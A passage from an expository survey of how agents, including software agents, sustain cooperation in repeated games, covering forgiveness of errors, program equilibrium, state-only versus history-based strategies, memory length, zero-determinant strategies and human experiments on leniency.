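In ordinary Pong, the threshold rule did as well as amTFT and needed far less computation. In risky Pong, luck can delay its response to defection. After a defector scores ten times, there is a 35% chance that its opponent hasn't lost anything yet, in which case a threshold agent would still be cooperating. In games of 1,000 time steps, the threshold agent's partners did better by defecting. Longer games would help, because luck evens out. Defecting against amTFT was still unprofitable, but two amTFT agents did worse together than two threshold agents.

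Luck can also make a well-meaning partner look bad. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe an experiment in which one person divides money by choosing between two dice, one likely to produce an equal split and the other unlikely to. An agent that judges by results will condemn someone who chose the die that favored an equal split but had a bad roll. Many people do the same. By Rand and colleagues' count, 37% of the participants in that experiment responded only to the roll, 47% to both the roll and the choice of die, and none to the choice alone. Those pairs met only once, so nobody could gain by encouraging good intentions. In Rand and colleagues' repeated games, where players do gain from encouraging them, people gave intentions much more weight.

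### Feigned motives and staged accidents

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake being a Bayesian Reciprocator without behaving like one, because the behaviour is itself the signal. This is true while the faking lasts, and the partner loses nothing during that time, but it stops being true when the stakes change. A patient exploiter can cooperate in twenty small deals, where it would gain little by defecting, and then defect in a large one. An agent should therefore learn less from a partner's cooperation when the partner had little to gain by defecting. It can do this only if it has considered that the partner may be a patient exploiter.

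Stated motives are easier to fake than conduct. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, ran a similar experiment with errors in which participants could tell each other what they had meant to do. Most messages were honest, although most participants lied at least occasionally. The messages raised cooperation when cooperating was very profitable and lowered it when it was not. Stated motives therefore seem to help mainly when people already have a selfish reason to cooperate, and an agent needs them least in that situation.

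An agent can lose more by leaving a type of partner off its list than by being lied to. Suppose it considers only the two types in the worked example, and its partner deliberately defects in every fourth round. Each cycle of three cooperations and one defection multiplies the odds that the partner is a reciprocator by 19 × 19 = 361. The agent grows more confident of this while averaging 22.5 points to the partner's 31.75. If the agent had initially given this kind of exploiter even a 1% chance and split the rest equally between the other two types, that probability would have risen to about 28% after one cycle and 88% after two.

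No list can cover every possible exploiter, but an agent can check whether any type on its list fits what it has seen. A reciprocator with a 5% error rate has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of slipping ten or more times in forty rounds. An agent that sees this many slips should doubt its list, even though "reciprocator" is still the best explanation on it.

Forgiving accidents also gives partners a reason to fake them. A partner that defects on purpose in one round out of twenty, in addition to defecting by accident in 5% of rounds, gains 7 points from each deliberate defection, while the agent loses 30. Even an agent that knows what to look for would need about 145 rounds on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the partner's defection rate is 10% rather than 5%, so in games that average five rounds it would almost never find out.

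The agent can remove the incentive to stage accidents by asking for amends whatever the cause, as in van Damme's arrangement. Honest partners must then make amends for real accidents too. Knowing the motive is therefore most useful when accidents are frequent or amends are burdensome, and when evidence about the motive is hard to fake.

### Reading the partner's program

Software agents can inspect a partner's decision procedure directly, which people cannot do. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program that can read the other's text before choosing an action. If both submit "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect", each earns 30 in the running example. A player who submits anything else faces defection and earns at most 17, so neither gains by changing its program. They cooperate in a single meeting, without any past or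 future interaction.

Tennenholtz also proves a folk theorem for one-round games. Programs of this kind can support any payoffs that the players can reach by choosing their actions independently and that give each player at least its minimax payoff. These payoffs can be unequal, as they can in repeated games.

Comparing texts is fragile, because two programs that follow the same rule but differ in spacing will defect against each other. A program can instead look for a mathematical proof that its partner will cooperate, and cooperate if it finds one. Barasz and colleagues (2014) study such programs in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two of them will cooperate, even though each needs a proof that the other will, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem: if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement. In practice,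 however, it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) therefore replaces proof with simulation. Its program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the partner's program playing against it and copies the partner's simulated action. If both players submit this program, each simulation may start another, but every step has probability ε of ending the chain with cooperation. Each earlier program in the chain copies that cooperation, so both players cooperate with probability 1.

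Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates only with probability ε. The defector earns 37ε + 17(1 − ε) on average, which is less than 30 if ε is below 0.65. This is grim trigger's condition of δ above 0.35, with 1 − ε in place of δ. The conditions match because the chain of simulations works like a repeated game in which each round has a probability of 1 − ε of being followed by another. The program plays tit-for-tat in this game, responding to simulated moves instead of a real history.

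With ε = 0.05, a program needs an average of 19 simulations before it can act, and it earns about 16 points against defectors. With ε = 0.5, it needs an average of only one, but it cooperates with defectors half the time and earns 8.5 points against them.

With three players, the simulations may never end. If each program simulates both of the others and ε = 0.05, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how many simulated rounds there will be. Programs can then react to the whole simulated history and support any feasible payoffs above the minimax level. They also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot support every outcome that comparing the programs' texts can.

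All of these methods require that agents can read or run each other's programs, that the programs finish, and that the program an agent inspects is the one that later acts. Tennenholtz assumes a computer that receives all the programs and runs them. Companies that deploy agents on their own servers have no such shared computer, and may not want to reveal how their agents bargain. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the programs could be prompts that a language model interprets. Partners would then have to see the full prompt and know which model runs it. A simulation would be informative only if the simulated agent could not tell it from a real interaction.

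## Whether past conduct can be made part of the state

A state-only player may react to anything in the payoff-relevant state. If past conduct counts as part of that state, grim trigger is a state-only strategy like any other. But if the conduct has no effect on payoffs, counting it only relabels history as state and doesn't settle the dispute. A defection can affect payoffs by depleting a shared resource, changing what the players want or leaving one of them short of money. Even a player who looks only at the present then has a reason to take the defection into account.

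### Calling the history a state

Garrido-Merchán's tautology, that a repeated game is a stochastic game whose state is the history, is exact but has little practical use. Each round adds a pair of actions to the state, so the prisoner's dilemma has more than a trillion possible states after 20 rounds, and no state occurs twice in the same game. A program that learns about each state separately would have almost no data on any of them.

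Making past conduct part of the state changes no payoffs or options, so the different histories still count as a single payoff-relevant state in Maskin and Tirole's sense. The question of whether an agent should react to history becomes whether it should react to parts of the state that affect no payoff.

Calling a record of past conduct part of "the state" can still mislead. Suppose an economist adds to the plain prisoner's dilemma a variable that records whether anyone has defected, and looks for equilibria in strategies that depend only on "the state". In the running example, cooperation is an equilibrium outcome whenever δ is at least 0.35. Without the variable, defection is the only equilibrium outcome, although the game is the same.

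### When defection damages the environment

In the fishing example, overfishing lowered the stock, so the past affected payoffs without any relabelling. Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, studied how cooperation evolves under this kind of feedback. In their main two-player model, a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the partner 2 in a good game or 1.2 in a poor one. The players play the good game if both cooperated in the previous round, and the poor one otherwise.

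The researchers simulated a population of 100 in which members tend to copy those who earn more and occasionally try a random new strategy. A strategy could depend on the current game and on what both players did in the last round. One move in a thousand went wrong, and players did not discount the future. The population soon reached almost full cooperation. Populations that played only the good game or only the poor one cooperated much less.

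The strategy behind this success is win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players did the same thing in the previous round and defects otherwise. If two such players are cooperating and one defects once, both defect in the next round and cooperate again in the round after that. The table shows what the defector earns over those three rounds.

| Game | Round of the defection | Next round | Round after that | Total | Total without the defection |
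|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes with the players' actions | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 3 |
| Always good | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Always poor | 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

In the changing game, the defector loses both because its partner retaliates and because the two then resume cooperation in the poor game. With retaliation alone, the defector would break even in the good game and gain in the poor one.

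Win-stay, lose-shift depends on history because, in the poor game, it defects after a one-sided defection and cooperates after a mutual one, although the payoffs and options are the same in both cases. Players who condition only on the state could also sustain cooperation by cooperating in the good game and defecting in the poor one. A player who defected in the good game would then earn 2 once and 0 in every later round, instead of 1 in every round, so this rule is an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.5. The rule works like grim trigger, except that players respond to the poor game instead of remembering the defection, and it recovers just as badly from mistakes. After one mistaken defection, the players stay in the poor game until both cooperate by mistake in the same round, which takes a million rounds on average at Hilbe and colleagues' error rate.

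State-only players can get back to the good game if they randomise. With δ = 0.99, it is an equilibrium for both to cooperate in the good game and to cooperate with a probability of about 0.82 in the poor one, which returns them to the good game after about one and a half rounds on average. So players don't need history to sustain cooperation in this game. The strategy that used history won in Hilbe and colleagues' main simulations, but those simulations did not include strategies that randomise on purpose.

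History matters more when the environment does not react to a lone defector. Hilbe and colleagues tried all eight rules under which the last round's actions alone determine which of the two games comes next. With the payoffs above, cooperation evolved under only two of them. Both rules lead to the good game after mutual cooperation and to the poor game after mutual defection, and they differ only in where a one-sided defection leads. If it leads to the good game, players who condition only on the current state cannot sustain full cooperation, because a lone defector stays in the good game with a partner who keeps cooperating. Players who retaliate can sustain it, because their retaliation moves both players to the poor game.

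Another simulation separated the effect of real consequences from the effect of labels alone. Four players each decided whether to pay 1 into a common pot, which was multiplied and shared equally. The model had five states, one for each possible number of contributors in the previous round, and the researchers varied how the multiplier depended on the state.

| Effect of defection on the pot | Multiplier after 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 contributions | Cooperation |
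|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 1.6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 90% |
| Gradual | 1.6, 1.45, 1.3, 1.15, 1 | 77% |
| Delayed | 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1 | 68% |
| None | 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6 | 15% |

In all four versions, players could react to the same information about the last round, so the differences between versions come from payoffs, not memory. In the last version, the five states only label what happened, which does little to increase cooperation. Players earned the most in the version with the harshest multipliers, about 0.54 a round compared with 0.09 when the pot never deteriorated.

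Sometimes the environment alone can sustain cooperation. In another of Hilbe and colleagues' models, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, and any defection leads to a timeout in which nobody earns anything. The timeout has a one-half chance of ending each round, so it lasts two rounds on average. A player who defects against an unconditional cooperator at every opportunity therefore averages 1 per round, while one who cooperates earns 2, so unconditional cooperation is stable even though nobody retaliates.

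The environment can also preserve the gains from defection. Hilbe and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which the first player to defect against a cooperating partner gains a permanent advantage. Every later round repeats the payoffs from that defection, a gain for the defector and a loss for its partner, whatever either player does. Under these rules, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome. The partner may remember the defection but can no longer punish it.

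### When defection changes what players want

Past conduct can also affect payoffs through the players' preferences. Stähler (1996), in *Markov perfection and cooperation in repeated games*, adds to the utility function a "compliance" variable that changes when a player defects. Past defections then belong to the payoff-relevant state, so players who condition only on the state can sustain cooperation in situations that economists usually model as a plain repeated prisoner's dilemma. Stähler discusses this for a trigger strategy and a weakly renegotiation-proof strategy.

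How much this achieves depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that, in the running example, a player who has ever defected feels guilty and loses k points in every later round. If its partner cooperates unconditionally and δ = 0.8, defecting forever earns a discounted average of 37 − 0.8k points per round, compared with 30 for cooperating. Guilt alone therefore deters defection only if k is at least 8.75, which is more than the 7 points a player gains by defecting in one round.

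Now suppose that both players defect as soon as either has something to feel guilty about. A defection then brings an average of just under 21, however small k is. Guilt is part of the state because it affects payoffs, so the players' strategies still depend only on the state. But the guilt itself no longer deters anyone, and only lets state-only players play grim trigger. Maskin and Tirole would reject this equilibrium, since it has no counterpart among the state-only equilibria of the game without guilt. Stähler's approach is a real alternative to conditioning on history only if players care a good deal about their own past conduct.

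### When a balance keeps track of help

A balance of money also changes with past conduct, and it can determine what an agent can buy. In *History Matters*, Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026) tested this with two Q-learners, simple reinforcement learners that estimate how much reward each action will bring in each state. The agents take turns over 20 steps. On its turn, an agent can either do nothing or help the other, which lowers its own reward by 1 and raises the other's by 100. Each agent knows the step number and whose turn it is, but not what the other did before. After 5,000 episodes of training, neither agent ever helped, and both earned 0. This is to be expected, because an agent that cannot see whether it was helped cannot help in return.

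Lu and colleagues then gave each agent one token, which did not count as reward, and added the token balances to the state. Before each turn, the agent that would benefit could give the other a token in exchange for help. With this change, the agents helped at every turn, and each earned 10 × 100 − 10 × 1 = 990 per episode.

Nearly all of this improvement comes from the contract that goes with the token. An agent that has received a token must help, which removes the temptation to keep the token and do nothing that creates the dilemma. Agents only have to learn that handing over a token brings 100 points. On the last step, the agent whose turn it is gives up 1 point for a token it can never spend, which a selfish agent would not do without the contract.

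The spending limit had no effect on the result, because each agent got its token back before needing it again. A rule requiring agents to help whenever asked, without tokens, would have allowed the same 990. Lu and colleagues compared the full mechanism only with no mechanism, so their experiment doesn't show what the tokens contribute.

Tokens could contribute more if helping were voluntary and a helper received its payment automatically. An agent that kept refusing would save 1 point each time but would soon have no token left to buy help worth 100 points, so it would have a selfish reason to help that depended only on the current balances. Someone would still have to enforce the payments, and the agents must not know which step is the last. If they knew, they would have no selfish reason to help at that step, because a token earned then could never be spent, and by backward induction they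 would have none at any earlier step.

Without enforcement, a token has value only if the agents choose to treat it as valuable, which is again Maskin and Tirole's "bootstrapping". *Discounted Stochastic Games with Voluntary Transfers* analyses payments that players are free to withhold. In the simple equilibria it describes, actions depend only on the current state as long as everyone complies. But these equilibria also include a separate phase for punishing each player, so players must still keep track of who failed to comply.

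### A favour returned at no cost

Lu and colleagues also give an example in which the past has no effect on later payoffs, and agents do better by remembering it. In the first of two steps, agent A can give up 0.1 to bring agent B 1. In the second, B can bring A 9 at no cost to itself. A coin toss between the two steps decides whether B also receives 10, whatever either agent does. Suppose B returns the favour if A helped and otherwise does nothing. A then helps, and the expected returns are

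A: −0.1 + 9 = 8.9

B: 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.

The state in the second step is the result of the coin toss, which A cannot influence. If B looks only at the state, it treats A the same whether or not A helped, so A keeps its 0.1 and B gets 5. A's own return is then 0 if B helps after neither result of the toss, 4.5 if B helps after one of them, and 9 if B helps after both. The best total without history is therefore 14, compared with 14.9 when B reciprocates.

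The example depends on B being exactly indifferent. If helping lowered B's payoff by even 0.01, B would refuse in the second step, since nothing comes afterwards. A would foresee this and not help either, so the only equilibrium would give A 0 and B 5, with or without history. If helping raised B's payoff slightly, B would always help, and A would again have no reason to give up its 0.1. Bhaskar and colleagues' small private shocks remove this kind of indifference.

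Reciprocity would be more robust if the two steps might be repeated. Suppose helping lowers B's payoff by 0.01 and neither agent helps again after a refusal. B then does strictly better by returning the favour if the chance of another repetition is more than 1%, because A's help is worth much more to B than the 0.01 it gains by refusing.

Lu and colleagues remark that the return from a history-dependent policy is "at least as good" as that from a state-only one, because state-only policies are a special case. This is true of the best outcome the agents can reach, and also of the best equilibrium, since every state-only equilibrium remains an equilibrium when players may use history. But access to history does not guarantee an improvement. In the two-step example, the outcome in which A gets 0 and B gets 5 is still an equilibrium. In Vespa and Wilson's two-state game, history can leave one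 player worse off than state-only play would.

Someone therefore has to choose among the equilibria. Lu and colleagues' algorithm lists those in which no agent randomises, then returns one that is best for an agent selected in advance. Agents with different owners may disagree about which agent to select.

### How short a summary can be

Agents can react to the past without remembering all of it. In *Restricted Feedback in Long Term Relationships*, Doraszelski and Escobar (2011) developed a method for finding the equilibrium payoffs when players see only a summary of past play. The summary can be the whole history, the last few signals or a single bit, and the method extends to games with payoff-relevant states. The equilibrium still holds if players forget everything the summary leaves out.

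In one of their examples, the summary is a switch that stays on while both players cooperate and goes off permanently the first time either defects. With the running example's payoffs and δ of at least 0.35, the only possible equilibrium outcomes are permanent cooperation and permanent defection. The unequal three-round cycle, which sufficiently patient players can sustain when they condition on the full history, is no longer possible because the first exploitation turns the switch off. The restriction still allows equal cooperation, but it prevents the players from returning to cooperation after a mistake.

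In Doraszelski and Escobar's main application, a seller meets a new customer in every round, and each sale produces a good or bad signal about the seller's effort, such as a review. Customers want the premium product only if the seller makes an effort. Suppose the seller earns 4 from selling the premium product with effort and 5 without, and earns 0 from selling the basic product with effort and 2 without. A review is good with probability 0.9 if the seller made an effort and 0.4 if not. The next table applies their formulas to these numbers.

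| What customers see | Lowest δ for premium sales | Seller's best average payoff | Chance of punishment after a bad review, at δ = 0.8 | Length of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All past reviews | 0.53 | 3.8 | 28% | Permanent |
| The last review only | 0.67 | 3.8 | 83% | One round |

During a punishment, customers buy the basic product and the seller makes no effort. Customers who see only the last review cannot punish for long, so they have to punish more often. If the seller's δ is at least 0.67, the more frequent punishment does no harm, and customers don't need the rest of the history. If δ is between 0.53 and 0.67, only customers with a longer memory can sustain premium sales.

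A memory of one review also requires the seller and the customer to see the same random draw after a bad review, so that both know whether this is a round of punishment. The seller must also be willing to stop making an effort during the punishment. With the review probabilities above, the seller would rather work for a good review if the basic product earns less than 1 without effort. Customers who expected that effort would want the premium product, so the punishment would not hold. No premium sales would then be possible with a memory of one review, however patient the seller was.

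## How much history to use when actions are misread

Customers who see only a seller's last review can discipline a patient seller as well as customers who see every review. But some bad reviews result from bad luck, and some defections are mistakes or misunderstandings. An agent that uses history must therefore choose how far back to look and how readily to forgive.

### How errors spread between two players

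A memory-one strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round. Outcomes list the player's own action first, so CD means that the player cooperated and its partner defected. When two players use memory-one strategies, the outcomes form a Markov chain, and *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe, 2024) explains how to calculate the players' payoffs from it.

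Suppose that two tit-for-tat players each do the opposite of what they intend in 1% of rounds. After CD, the player means to defect and its partner means to cooperate. The next outcome is DC with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. It is CC or DD with probability 0.0099 each, if one of them slips, and CD with probability 0.0001, if both do. Repeating this for the other three outcomes gives a table of 16 probabilities. In the long run, each outcome takes up a fixed share of the rounds, and the player's average payoff is

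30 × (share of CC) + 0 × (share of CD) + 37 × (share of DC) + 17 × (share of DD).

Two tit-for-tat players spend a quarter of the time both cooperating, a quarter both defecting and half taking turns exploiting each other, so each averages 84/4 = 21 instead of 30. Making errors rarer doesn't change this long-run average, because cooperation then lasts longer but also takes longer to restore.

But the decline is slow. With a 1% error rate, the expected payoff in the fiftieth round is still 23.7, and in games with δ = 0.8, which last five rounds on average, two tit-for-tat players average about 29. So errors do the most damage when they are frequent or the relationship is long.

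A tit-for-tat player that mistakes its partner's cooperation for defection will defect in the next round, which has the same effect as trying to cooperate in that round and defecting by accident.

The table applies the same calculation to several memory-one rules, with 1% errors and no discounting.

| Rule | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Average against a copy | Average against always-defect |
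|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 21.0 | 16.9 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, 65% | 1 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.65 | 29.7 | 6.2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 29.5 | 8.8 |
| Grim trigger, one-round version | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17.1 | 17.0 |

### Forgiving a defection or starting again

Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability g after its partner defects. Too much generosity would invite exploitation. Glynatsi and colleagues give the highest safe value of g as

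min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)} = min{0.77, 0.65} = 0.65.

The 0.77 limit applies to a partner that defects once and then cooperates. It gains 7 points, but in the next round it gets 0 instead of 30 with probability 1 − g. The 0.65 limit applies to a partner that always defects. It averages 37g + 17(1 − g), which exceeds 30 if g is above 0.65. Both limits are for players who don't discount the future. With δ = 0.8, the limit for a partner that always defects falls to about 0.56, because the punishment comes later than the gain.

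An agent will often score higher by forgiving less than it safely could. Forgiving 10% of defections raises the average score between two copies of the agent from 21 to 28.1. Raising the rate to 65% adds only 1.5 points between copies and loses 9 points against a partner that always defects. Forgiving 10% therefore scores higher if more than about one partner in seven always defects and the rest are copies of the agent.

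Generous tit-for-tat also shares a weakness with tit-for-tat, because the injured player would rather not punish. With g = 0.65, a player who defects after its partner's slip gains 7 points now, but lowers the chance that the partner cooperates in the next round by 0.35, and so loses 10.5 points on average. In the donation game, the gain and the loss are equal when g is at its limit, so the player loses nothing by punishing.

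Win-stay, lose-shift does not have this problem. A player using it repeats its last action after a good payoff (30 or 37) and changes it after a bad one (0 or 17). This is the same rule as the milder alternative to grim trigger that punishes with one round of mutual defection. Two such players therefore cooperate again two rounds after a mistake, as Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) explain in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*.

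The rule deters deliberate defection under the condition already worked out for the running example:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P) = 7/13, or about 0.54.

Fudenberg and colleagues give the equivalent condition for the donation game, δ ≥ c/(b − c). With Garrido-Merchán's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, δ would have to be 1, which rules the strategy out for players who discount the future. The strategy also does badly against a committed defector, because it tries cooperation again after every round of mutual defection.

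### Punishment when nobody has cheated

In these examples, both players see which actions were carried out. Under imperfect monitoring, they see only a signal that depends partly on chance. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies firms that agree to restrict their output but see only the market price. The price falls if a rival secretly produces more or if demand is weak. In the paper's equilibrium, a low enough price sets off a temporary price war, even though no firm has cheated.

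The running example shows why the firms can't overlook bad luck. Suppose the two players don't see each other's actions, and their average payoffs are as before. After each round, both see a signal, which is bad with probability 0.1 if both cooperated and 0.6 if one defected. If a bad signal had no consequences, each would defect. With δ = 0.8, one round of mutual defection after a bad signal doesn't deter defection, but two rounds do. The players then average about 28.4, compared with 26.3 if they defected forever after the first bad signal.

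In the long run, these players spend a sixth of all rounds punishing each other. Each knows that the other has cooperated whenever it was supposed to, so neither learns anything about the other's motives from a bad signal. An agent that reacted only to evidence of bad intentions would therefore never punish here. Punishing more gently reduces the harm from false alarms, but the punishment must still outweigh the gain from cheating.

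### What a longer memory can gain from a fixed opponent

Looking further back, a natural way to handle errors, brings no additional payoff against a fixed memory-one opponent in an infinitely repeated game without discounting. Press and Dyson (2012) proved this in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. Against such an opponent, any strategy with a long memory cooperates with some frequency after each of CC, CD, DC and DD. A memory-one rule with the same four frequencies produces the same long-run shares of the four outcomes, because the opponent reacts only to the last outcome. It therefore earns the same average payoff.

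The result extends to opponents who look back n rounds, and n rounds of memory are enough against them. Glynatsi and colleagues show that if an opponent considers only the other player's last n actions, that player can do as well as possible by following a fixed sequence of actions, such as alternating between defection and cooperation, without looking at what the opponent does.

But the four frequencies in Press and Dyson's argument depend on the opponent. An agent that doesn't know whom it faces needs one rule for all its partners, and a longer memory can help it tell them apart. In the earlier example of a reciprocator and an exploiter, a defection was strong evidence in the first round but barely mattered after three rounds of cooperation. A memory-one agent that had cooperated would see only CD in both cases, so it would have to respond the same way.

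Press and Dyson also found that some memory-one players can control how the two players' payoffs are related, whatever the partner does and however much it remembers. Their strategies are called zero-determinant because a step in the proof makes the determinant of a matrix zero. *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* describes four main types. The table gives an example of each in the running game, without errors or discounting. Each rule lists the probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD, and each pair of payoffs lists the player's average first, then its partner's.

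| Type | What the player enforces | Rule | Against always-cooperate | Against always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Both average the same | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 30, 30 | 17, 17 |
| Extortionate | Partner's gain above 17 is half the player's | 0.87, 0.43, 0.54, 0 | 31.4, 24.2 | 17, 17 |
| Generous | Partner's shortfall from 30 is half the player's | 1, 0.56, 0.67, 0.13 | 30, 30 | 13.1, 21.6 |
| Equalizer | Partner averages 25 | 0.8, 0.52, 1, 0.32 | 31.2, 25 | 10.2, 25 |

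The fair rule is tit-for-tat. Under the extortionate rule, a partner who only wants more points can do no better than to cooperate every time, although the player using the rule then takes twice as much of the gain as the partner does. If players discount the future, they can enforce such relations between their scores only when the discount factor is high enough.

Press and Dyson concluded that extortion would beat any opponent that simply adapts to raise its own payoff, including an evolving one. This is true of a single pair, but success in a population also depends on how a player does against everyone else. *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020) points out that a zero-determinant player can't control matches it doesn't play in. Two players using the extortionate rule in the table can satisfy both their demands only if each averages 17. In a population of such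 players, a newcomer that always cooperates averages 24.2 and can spread.

*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) finds more generally that zero-determinant strategies are not evolutionarily stable and evolve into less coercive ones. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) finds that in all but the smallest populations, generous zero-determinant strategies do well and can replace any non-cooperative one. Under some conditions they also do better than win-stay, lose-shift. A generous player never averages more than its partner, but two generous players average 30 together.

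### Which longer memories sustain cooperation

A player that remembers two rounds can overlook an isolated defection. Tit-for-two-tats defects only if its partner defected in both of the last two rounds. In the running example with 1% errors, it averages 29.8 against a copy of itself and 16.7 against a partner that always defects, so it is close to the best figure in both columns of the first table. But a partner that defects every other round never triggers punishment, and it averages 33.5 while the tit-for-two-tats player averages 15.

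Glynatsi and colleagues looked for longer-memory strategies that can't be exploited in this way. They study players who respond to the partner's last n actions and are never the first to defect. In the donation game with n = 2, full cooperation is an equilibrium if such a player cooperates

- with certainty if the partner cooperated twice,
- with an average probability of at most 1 − c/(2b) if the partner cooperated once, where the average is over the two possible orders,
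- with a probability of at most 1 − c/b if the partner defected twice.

If giving costs half as much as the recipient gains, these limits are 75% after one defection and 50% after two. A player who only counts defections can use a memory of any length. With n rounds of memory, each remembered defection must lower the player's probability of cooperating by at least c/(nb), which is 5 percentage points for ten rounds at the same costs and benefits.

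A longer memory therefore allows a milder reaction in each round, but the total punishment is no smaller. A defection stays in memory for n rounds and lowers the help the defector can expect from its partner by at least c/n in each, so the defector loses at least the c it saved.

By the same method, a player in the running example that remembers two rounds but ignores the order of events can cooperate at most 86% of the time after one defection and 65% after two. Tit-for-two-tats fails because it always cooperates after one defection. If it did so only 86% of the time, a partner that alternated between cooperating and defecting would average no more than 30.

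In the published version of the paper, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) also consider errors. If errors are extremely rare, nearly all these strategies remain approximate equilibria, meaning that a player can gain very little by departing from them. For more frequent errors, they identify a smaller group of strategies that still sustain cooperation in the donation game. With one round of memory, this group contains only generous tit-for-tat. Longer memories add versions of it that punish after a delay. It is an open question whether any other strategies of this kind still sustain cooperation when errors are frequent.

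An equilibrium can exist without a population ever reaching it, so Glynatsi and colleagues also simulated how strategies evolve. They started with 100 unconditional defectors and repeatedly introduced a random new strategy, which either took over the population or died out. Cooperation increased as memory grew from one round to three, but it increased much less if players only counted defections. Cooperation rates were high only when the strategies that sustain full cooperation became common.

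Players evolved to react more strongly to a defection in the last round than to one in the round before that, although the equilibrium conditions treat the two alike. Glynatsi and colleagues explain that randomly drawn strategies never cooperate with complete certainty, and that among such slightly unreliable cooperators, those who punish immediately are harder to displace.

Part of the benefit of longer memory may also come from how the simulations generate new strategies. If cooperation requires a small enough sacrifice, then as memory gets longer, the strategies that sustain it make up a growing share of all possible strategies relative to those that sustain mutual defection. A randomly generated strategy is then more likely to be close to one that sustains cooperation. This matters less for an agent whose designer chooses its strategy deliberately.

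Longer memory also greatly increases the number of possible strategies. A player that remembers one round has 16 strategies that don't randomise, and a player that remembers two rounds has 65,536. An agent that learns by trial and error therefore has to search through far more strategies for what may be a small gain.

### How people use memory when mistakes happen

Fudenberg and colleagues tested how 384 people deal with errors. Their sessions included the hidden-choice games that Rand and colleagues later used for comparison, with the same rules. The benefit to the partner ranged from 3 to 8 points, and in most sessions the computer reversed one choice in eight. Subjects knew when it had reversed their own choice but not when it had reversed their partner's.

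The table covers the last four games of each session. "Lenient" is how often subjects kept cooperating after their partner's first defection, and "forgiving" is how often they resumed cooperating after they had begun to punish.

| Benefit to partner | Error rate | Cooperation | Lenient | Forgiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1/8 | 32% | Under 30% | 15% |
| 4 points | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
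| 5 points | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 8 points | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 8 points | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 8 points | None | 78% | 42% | 19% |

People were more lenient when there were errors, and many said afterwards that they had taken the first defection for an accident. An error rate of 1/16 did not reduce cooperation. Leniency was rare when the benefit was 3 points, a level at which permanent defection is the only equilibrium.

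Errors also led people to look further back. The researchers estimated that about two-thirds of subjects used strategies with more than one round of memory in games with errors, compared with about a quarter in games without them. Rand and colleagues inferred that people used some of this memory to guess what their partner had intended.

No subject appeared to use win-stay, lose-shift, even when the benefit was 8 points, where it is an equilibrium. They were right to avoid it, as Fudenberg and colleagues found when they simulated how each strategy would have done against the mix of strategies in the experiment. The next table shows the average points per game when the benefit was 8 and the error rate was 1/8.

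| Strategy | Points per game |
|---|---|
| Tit-for-two-tats | 29.7 |
| Tit-for-tat | 29.0 |
| Always-cooperate | 28.1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 25.4 |
| Grim trigger | 24.0 |
| Always-defect | 21.0 |

Always-defect did worst, yet an estimated 23% of subjects used it. People who never try cooperation have little chance to learn that it would benefit them.

The success of tit-for-two-tats depended on the strategies it played against. It is not an equilibrium in any version of the experiment, because alternating between defection and cooperation does better against it. A strategy that defected in the first round and then followed tit-for-two-tats would have earned 0.2% more than tit-for-two-tats, but nobody seems to have used it. Software agents that search systematically for the best reply might find such strategies more quickly.

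Errors can make a lenient threat credible as well as useful. One lenient version of grim trigger ends cooperation only after two consecutive rounds with a defection. If there are no errors, a player can defect once at the start without being punished. Errors make that defection risky, because an accidental defection in the next round would end cooperation for good. With the 8-point benefit, the rule is an equilibrium if the error rate is between about 3% and 28%, but not if there are no errors.

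The games lasted only about eight rounds on average, so they give little information about strategies that punish for three or four rounds before forgiving. The main findings have some independent support. FORRT's catalogue of replication studies lists one successful replication, by Camerer and colleagues (2016), of *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*.

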